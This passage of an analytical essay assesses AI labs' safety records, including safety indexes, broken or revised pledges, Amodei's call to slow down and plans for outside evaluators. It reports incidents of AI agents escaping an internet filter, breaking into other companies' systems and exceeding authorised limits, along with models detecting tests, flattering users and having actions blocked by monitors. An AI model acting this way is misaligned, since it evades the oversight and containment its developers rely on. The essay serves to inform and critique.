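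The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades AI companies' conduct more broadly. For its summer 2026 index, seven experts judged nine companies in six categories, using public material and companies' survey answers, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Anthropic came first with a C+, and no company got an A in any category. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives overall scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind.

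| Company | Framework score, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Change in transparency score, 2024 to 2025 (Wan and colleagues) | Place among nine, summer 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | −5 | 1st (C+) |
| OpenAI | 33% | −14 | 2nd (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | −6 (all of Google) | 3rd (C) |
| Meta | 21% | −29 | 4th |
| Amazon | 18% | −2 | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | New in 2025 | 7th (fail) |
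| Mistral | No framework | −37 | 9th (fail) |

Meta's results depend heavily on what the grader measures. Its transparency score halved in 2025, yet the company rose from sixth to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's next ranking, and its framework scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind's. OpenAI took the lead in risk assessment in the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which credits the change to a broader set of tests and more work with outside testers. This is the kind of improvement we would expect from the race to the top, although OpenAI also had stronger models to test.

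There was less progress on the most serious risks. In the December 2025 edition, companies got Ds and Fs for their plans to control AI more capable than people, according to Fortune (2025). All nine failed in that category in the summer, although several had warned about this danger for years. Reviewers also found that the top four had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

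A separate study measured how well 16 companies had kept voluntary commitments they have made to the White House since 2023. Longterm Wiki lists results that vary widely by subject.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies scoring zero | Best performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety research | 71% | 2 of 16 | Several (100%) |
| Attacking their own models to find flaws | 62% | 3 of 16 | OpenAI (100%) |
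| Marking AI-generated content | 48% | 6 of 16 | Google (85%) |
| Letting outsiders report flaws | 34% | 8 of 16 | OpenAI (100%) |
| Protecting models from theft | 17% | 11 of 16 | Anthropic (75%) |

Companies did best at sharing research, which also helps them recruit scientists. They did worst at protecting models from theft, which is expensive and brings little publicity. A zero there means that outsiders had no evidence that the company had kept its word. The company may still have protected its models but kept the details private because they could help a thief.

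### After the break-ins of 2026

The incidents of summer 2026 show how labs responded to specific failures. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks) meant to prepare models for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

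On 20 September, despite the new precautions, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet filter and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped the run. It then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models where tools were involved, and would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Later that month, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

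Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning exercises for several weeks. It also reassigned engineers. These measures set Anthropic back, because a lab that stops testing and training falls behind its rivals. Halting the hacking tests also had a drawback for safety, because those tests show Anthropic and everyone else what a new model can do.

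A pause is meant to be temporary, so what the labs did differently afterwards matters more. A lasting change might be a rule that someone must confirm that a test is cut off from the internet before it begins. Labs could publish such rules without helping attackers, and outside auditors could then check whether staff followed them. The shelved release outlasted the immediate emergency more clearly than the other measures, because OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell. However, OpenAI was responding to new test results as well as the summer's break-ins.

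The incidents would have forced some of these changes even without disclosure. OpenAI had to contain its agents whether or not anyone outside the company knew about them. A company also has its own reasons to stop training a model that attacks other companies, including the risk of lawsuits. By August, OpenAI was also worried that Astra might reach the highest danger level for hacking in the company's safety framework. That concern could have justified a pause even if Hugging Face had never been attacked.

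Publication had its clearest effect on a rival. Without OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic might not have searched its own test records, and the break-ins it found there could have stayed hidden for much longer. This is the information route that Kolt and colleagues described, and it worked within days. It didn't depend on companies competing to look good, because Anthropic only needed to learn from OpenAI that such an incident could happen.

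Google's case could help to separate the two causes further, because months passed between Gemini's break-ins and the news of them. If Google tightened its tests over the summer, before the news came out in September, its own discovery or the other labs' announcements must have been enough to prompt the change. If it acted only afterwards, publicity about its own failure probably mattered more. Irregular, which had run tests for several of the labs involved, could also have made all of their tests safer by correcting its own procedures, even if none of the labs had published anything.

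### What labs still leave out

Labs publish most about the tests they run on finished models, and much less about what goes into the models and what happens after release. Wan and colleagues found that companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use their models and how the models affect the economy. Even the published tests often lack the detail other researchers would need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, which matters because a model that has seen the answers will look more capable than it is.

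The frameworks also have gaps. Stelling and colleagues found that no company had a clear process for discovering kinds of danger it had not already thought of. None gave a probability or severity for the disasters it described, and all scored below 25 per cent for stating how much risk they would accept. Without a clear limit, a lab can publish a worrying result and then decide the risk is acceptable, and nobody can show that it has broken its own rule.

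Outside reviews only partly fill these gaps. Brundage and colleagues rank audits in four levels by how much an auditor can verify without trusting the company, and they place the best current practice at the lowest level. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading labs. It would give auditors more confidence about the company as a whole, including models the company uses only internally. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

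Even so, the labs say more about AI risks than big companies usually do. Saeri and colleagues looked for public acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk by the world's 100 largest listed companies and by 100 others chosen at random from the next 900. They searched 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, using an AI model to sort the passages and people to check the results. Among the 100 largest companies, 32 per cent acknowledged no AI risk. The researchers estimate that 62 per cent of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, plus or minus about eight points.

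Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that 72 per cent of the large American companies in the S&P 500 named AI as a material risk in their 2025 annual reports, up from 12 per cent in 2023. This seems to conflict with the previous finding, but both can be true, since many of the companies in the global sample are not subject to American securities law. A company can also report AI as a risk because a rival with better AI might take its customers, without acknowledging that AI could harm anybody.

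The companies that acknowledged risks concentrated on familiar ones. More than half of all acknowledgements concerned discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy, or the devaluing of human creativity. Hardly any company mentioned competition that sacrifices safety for speed, or the concentration of power among those who control AI, although experts rated both among the most severe risks.

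The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was publicly listed when the researchers drew it in December 2025. Among the listed companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. If warning about misalignment were an easy way to impress investors, more of these companies would presumably have done it. Some may think the risk is remote, and others may worry that a written warning would be used against them in court. Most also have large businesses besides AI, so they have more to lose from frightening customers and less need to persuade anyone that their models are powerful.

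## Safety commitments under pressure to release

A lab that acknowledges a risk still has to decide whether to hold back a model because of it. At Anthropic, that decision affects most of the company's income. Models released in the six months to September 2026 brought in over 80 per cent of its third-quarter revenue. Mowshowitz puts the quarter's total at $16.8 billion, so the new models earned at least $13.4 billion.

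Anthropic would have kept some of that if it had released nothing since March, because many customers would have carried on using older versions of Claude. But it would have lost those who found a better model elsewhere, and they can leave easily. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and many of the largest have no long contract. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, about 12 times what it would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. The company needs sales to keep growing to pay for what it has already ordered.

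Anthropic has been open with investors about the pressure to release models. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier" and warned that delaying releases could slow its progress relative to rivals.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of others and a stated public purpose. Its stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The directors can therefore delay a dangerous model at shareholders' expense, but they have wide discretion over when to do so.

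OpenAI is under similar pressure. Obsolete recounts that in April 2025 the Financial Times reported the company had cut its safety testing from months to days. The same month, an OpenAI employee boasted of the fastest update yet to the company's standard model, GPT-4o. Days later OpenAI withdrew an update because the model was agreeing with almost anything users told it.

One way to judge what the labs did under this pressure is to ask whether a company that cared only about its image would have done the same.

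### The share of computing that goes to safety

Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in the draft prospectus that Reuters saw. It called this work "resource-intensive" and said the returns on it were unclear, but it also said it believed "the market will reward" safe systems.

Anthropic published a partial measure of its safety work on 17 September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. About 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12 per cent for research that AI carried out itself. Anthropic called the figures conservative because it counted computing that advanced both safety and capability equally as capability work.

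This rule could make a large difference to the reported share. If 20 per cent of the week's computing had served both aims equally, Anthropic could have reported 26 per cent by counting it all as safety. News coverage made the definition less clear. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* said that the computing went to "safety monitoring", a narrower activity than safety research.

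Anthropic chose to track computing partly because it is, in the company's words, "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). An outsider with enough access can count the chips and the hours, but would find it harder to establish what the hours were used for. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, argue that a definition has to work even when companies relabel their projects to get round it. They would rather count too much as capability work than too little. Anthropic's rule for mixed work also leans towards overcounting, but the company still classifies the work itself.

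The 6 per cent figure doesn't prove neglect, because some safety research depends more on skilled people than on computing power, and the week measured may have been unusual. A company that cared only about its image would probably not have published the figure, or would at least have used a looser definition. The headline figure in the same post, that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, is easier to explain as publicity because it also shows investors how capable Claude is.

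### The promise to define ASL-4

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and committed the company to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Keeping this commitment would have set the rules for the next level of danger before the company had a product that might break them.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections and announced that it had "ruled out" the need for ASL-4 protections. But Obsolete pointed out that the company's safety policy, which it had updated eight days before the release, did not define ASL-4 as promised.

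An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated", and that a revision in October 2024 had changed the levels to refer to sets of safeguards. Anthropic no longer had to define the next set in advance. After Obsolete published its article, Anthropic added that the current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. That was true, but the company had originally promised to have both thresholds and "warning sign evaluations" in place before it trained an ASL-3 model, and the new policy did not include those detailed tests. Obsolete offered no evidence that the tests would have changed the decision to release Opus 4.

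A separate problem is that Anthropic left the change out of its main list of revisions, though it appeared in a marked-up document linked from the same page. Anthropic denied that it could rewrite the policy at will, noting that the board must approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can generally choose most of the directors. But the trust was behind schedule in appointing directors. TIME had reported that it would appoint three of five by November 2024, and six months later Anthropic's website listed only four directors in total.

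A company that cared only about its image might well have kept this promise, since writing some tests would have hurt it less than a story about a broken commitment. Anthropic may have found it harder than expected to design tests for dangers that did not exist yet. That would be a reasonable excuse for missing the deadline, but the company should then have disclosed the delay prominently.

### The pledge to pause

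The 2023 policy also contained a potentially much more expensive promise, that Anthropic would pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe. Anthropic dropped this promise in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the replacement was a set of "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against.

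Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that commitments by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world is no safer if one lab pauses while the rest continue. Tech Trenches accepts this reasoning and finds it the most worrying part, because Anthropic could drop its pledge without anyone acting in bad faith. Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it made the pledge and $380 billion in the month it dropped it. Tech Trenches acknowledges that this timing doesn't show that money caused the change.

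Kaplan's argument has two problems. Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and could have foreseen that they might not pause. It may have hoped that other labs or governments would adopt the same rule, or thought the danger was further away than it was. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the company's belief in a race to the top, in which its example leads rivals to adopt safety frameworks, because the same influence could also lead them to drop their own pledges.

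Anthropic gave up the pledge openly and was criticised for it. A company concerned with its image could more easily have kept the wording until a model put it to the test. The revision is therefore some evidence that Anthropic is honest about what it would do in a close race, but it is also strong evidence that the original pledge did not bind the company.

OpenAI had written an exception into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI said, "we may adjust our requirements". The company said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and check that this did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. The reasoning resembles Kaplan's. Once a dangerous ability is available elsewhere, strict safeguards at OpenAI may lose it customers without protecting many people.

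Such exceptions are a problem because the least careful lab can trigger them. Suppose a lab has five rivals, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of holding back a dangerous model. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so about two-thirds of the time at least one rival releases first and the exception applies. OpenAI's conditions make its exception harder to abuse, but the company decides for itself whether it has met them.

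Under version 3.0 Anthropic also publishes risk reports. Outsiders can embarrass the company by criticising them, but they can't stop a release. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report about AI's role in AI research and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. The report relied on a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. That objection looks stronger since Anthropic reported that the share of research "led" by Claude had risen from about 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August.

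Rules that depend on test results can also fail because a model could detect a test, behave well, and pass when the test should have prevented its release. Anthropic warned investors that its models may detect when they are being tested, and called this a "significant limitation" on its ability to assess their safety.

### Promises and forgone releases

A promise that a company can take back is weak evidence of care because a careless company can risk making it too. In the earlier costly-signal example, delaying a model cost a careless lab 15 in lost sales, and a reputation for care was worth 10. Now suppose a lab only promises to delay, with a 50 per cent chance that it will ever have to. If it broke the promise, it would lose trust worth 4.

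| What the lab does | Average cost to a careless lab | Worth it for a reputation worth 10? |
|---|---|---|
| Promises to delay, and can break the promise at a cost of 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Promises to delay, and cannot break the promise | 7.5 | Yes |
| Delays a finished model now | 15 | No |

A careless lab may make a safety promise because it plans to break it, or because it may never have to keep it. But it won't actually delay a release if the delay would lose it more than the improved reputation is worth. A lab that later revokes a promise also keeps much of what it gained from making it, such as the staff who joined because of it.

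In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. This decision is closer to the last row. Dagens PS contrasts it with Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 5.5 only days earlier. OpenAI therefore gave up a release just when its main rival had a new product to sell.

OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so delaying an improved version lost it only the extra sales that version would have brought. If those sales had equalled 5 per cent of its revenue, each month of delay would have cost about $200 million. OpenAI could recover some of this by fixing the model and releasing it later.

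A company that cared only about its image might also have shelved the model that September, provided that its managers looked more than a few weeks ahead. After the Hugging Face attack, a public model that exceeded its authority inside customers' systems could have brought lawsuits and more investigations. Shelving the model is still better evidence of commitment to safety than a promise, because OpenAI gave up the benefits of a release immediately and nobody had to trust it to do so later. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI said what test results would allow it to release the model.

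### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", though he was not asking labs to stop training them. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a more capable group of agents might do. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes his view that "an extra year or two" of research before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

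His plan had three steps, and Anthropic undertook to carry out only the first by itself.

| Step | Who has to act | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators working inside each lab | Each lab | To do it alone |
| Common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress in democracies | The labs, in some cases with government support | To take part if others do |
| Agreements with authoritarian governments | Governments | To support the effort |

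Amodei had a legal reason for making the second step conditional, because competition law can treat an agreement between rivals to hold back their products as a cartel. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support, and Hindustan Times reported that he wanted a legal waiver for voluntary cooperation. But competition law does not stop one company from slowing down alone. Anthropic's reason for not doing so, which Kaplan gave in February, is that rivals would pull ahead.

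Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei published his essay. According to Dagens PS, the company explained at the launch that the call to slow down was largely based on its expectation that labs would soon be able to train models that fully automate AI research. Today's safeguards would not be enough for those models, it said, but Opus 5.5 was not one of them. This explanation is narrower than the sentence in the essay, which refers to AI models in general. Anthropic must have trained the model before the essay came out, so the release doesn't show that the company kept developing models at the same speed. Holding Opus 5.5 back would have demonstrated restraint much more convincingly than the essay did.

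The S-1 makes the narrower explanation harder to rely on. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve itself, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. If he is right, Anthropic is asking the industry to slow down the same work that it has told investors it must succeed at, and the two positions are compatible only if all the companies slow down together.

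Some people dismissed the essay as publicity for the flotation. According to Dagens PS, Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of that month's warnings might be marketing. The timing could support or undercut this view. Safety was already in the news after Jacob Coxon's resignation and the summer's hacks, so Amodei could expect a sympathetic audience, as Alberto points out in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Amodei was also about to sell shares, and Hindustan Times reported speculation that Anthropic's banks might lower the valuation or postpone the sale. If he had cared only about appearances, he could have published a milder essay or waited two months.

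The essay therefore partly passes the test. Amodei accepted some risk to the flotation by publishing the essay, but the slowdown he proposed has so far required Anthropic to give up little, because it depends on agreements that do not exist.

### How rivals answered

Sam Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Elon Musk backed the essay but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He said companies could choose to keep new abilities from the public instead. That would limit misuse by customers, but it wouldn't address Amodei's main concern, what labs do with AI internally.

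Altman and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, argued that the companies could pace themselves safely, while Mark Zuckerberg said that labs should rely on independent evaluators and advisers. President Trump called fears about the technology "a hoax" and rejected new rules. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Once both governments had reacted this way, rivals risked almost nothing by supporting a coordinated slowdown, because they could do so without expecting to have to take part in one.

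On 16 September, OpenAI also published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models and said it would publish more regularly. Unlike agreement in principle, these reports gave outsiders something to examine, though OpenAI chose which cases to include.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) wrote that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold [a model] back when something looks wrong". He also claimed that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, but adds that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances leave it little choice.

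### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the share of computing used for safety. Amodei wants them to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims.

Outside evaluation exposes a lab to more embarrassment than a system card does, because somebody else helps decide what to look for. For example, Anthropic says it screens every action its research agents take, and that in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. That is over 21,000 blocked actions. An evaluator could look at what the agents had been trying to do and whether the screening had missed anything similar, which readers can't learn from the total.

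A company's announcement that it will use outside evaluators is weak evidence that it takes safety seriously unless the terms are known. A company that cared only about its image would also like to make that announcement, but it would pick friendly evaluators, insist on approving their reports and end the arrangement after an unfavourable one. The most important terms are who chooses and pays the evaluators, and whether they can publish findings the company objects to. Brundage and colleagues proposed similar protections for auditors.

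A lab can also go back on a commitment to give evaluators access. But evaluators who lose access can tell the public if their contracts allow it, so breaking this commitment is riskier for the lab than revising its own policy.

Now that OpenAI has also decided to admit evaluators, Anthropic can no longer stand out by doing so, although both labs may become safer. Amodei says he encourages this sort of imitation when recruiting. He asks candidates who join because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the method but warns that candidates may name the practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other labs to overestimate its importance. Evaluators can find the same problems in a lab's systems even if the lab admitted them only to compete for staff.
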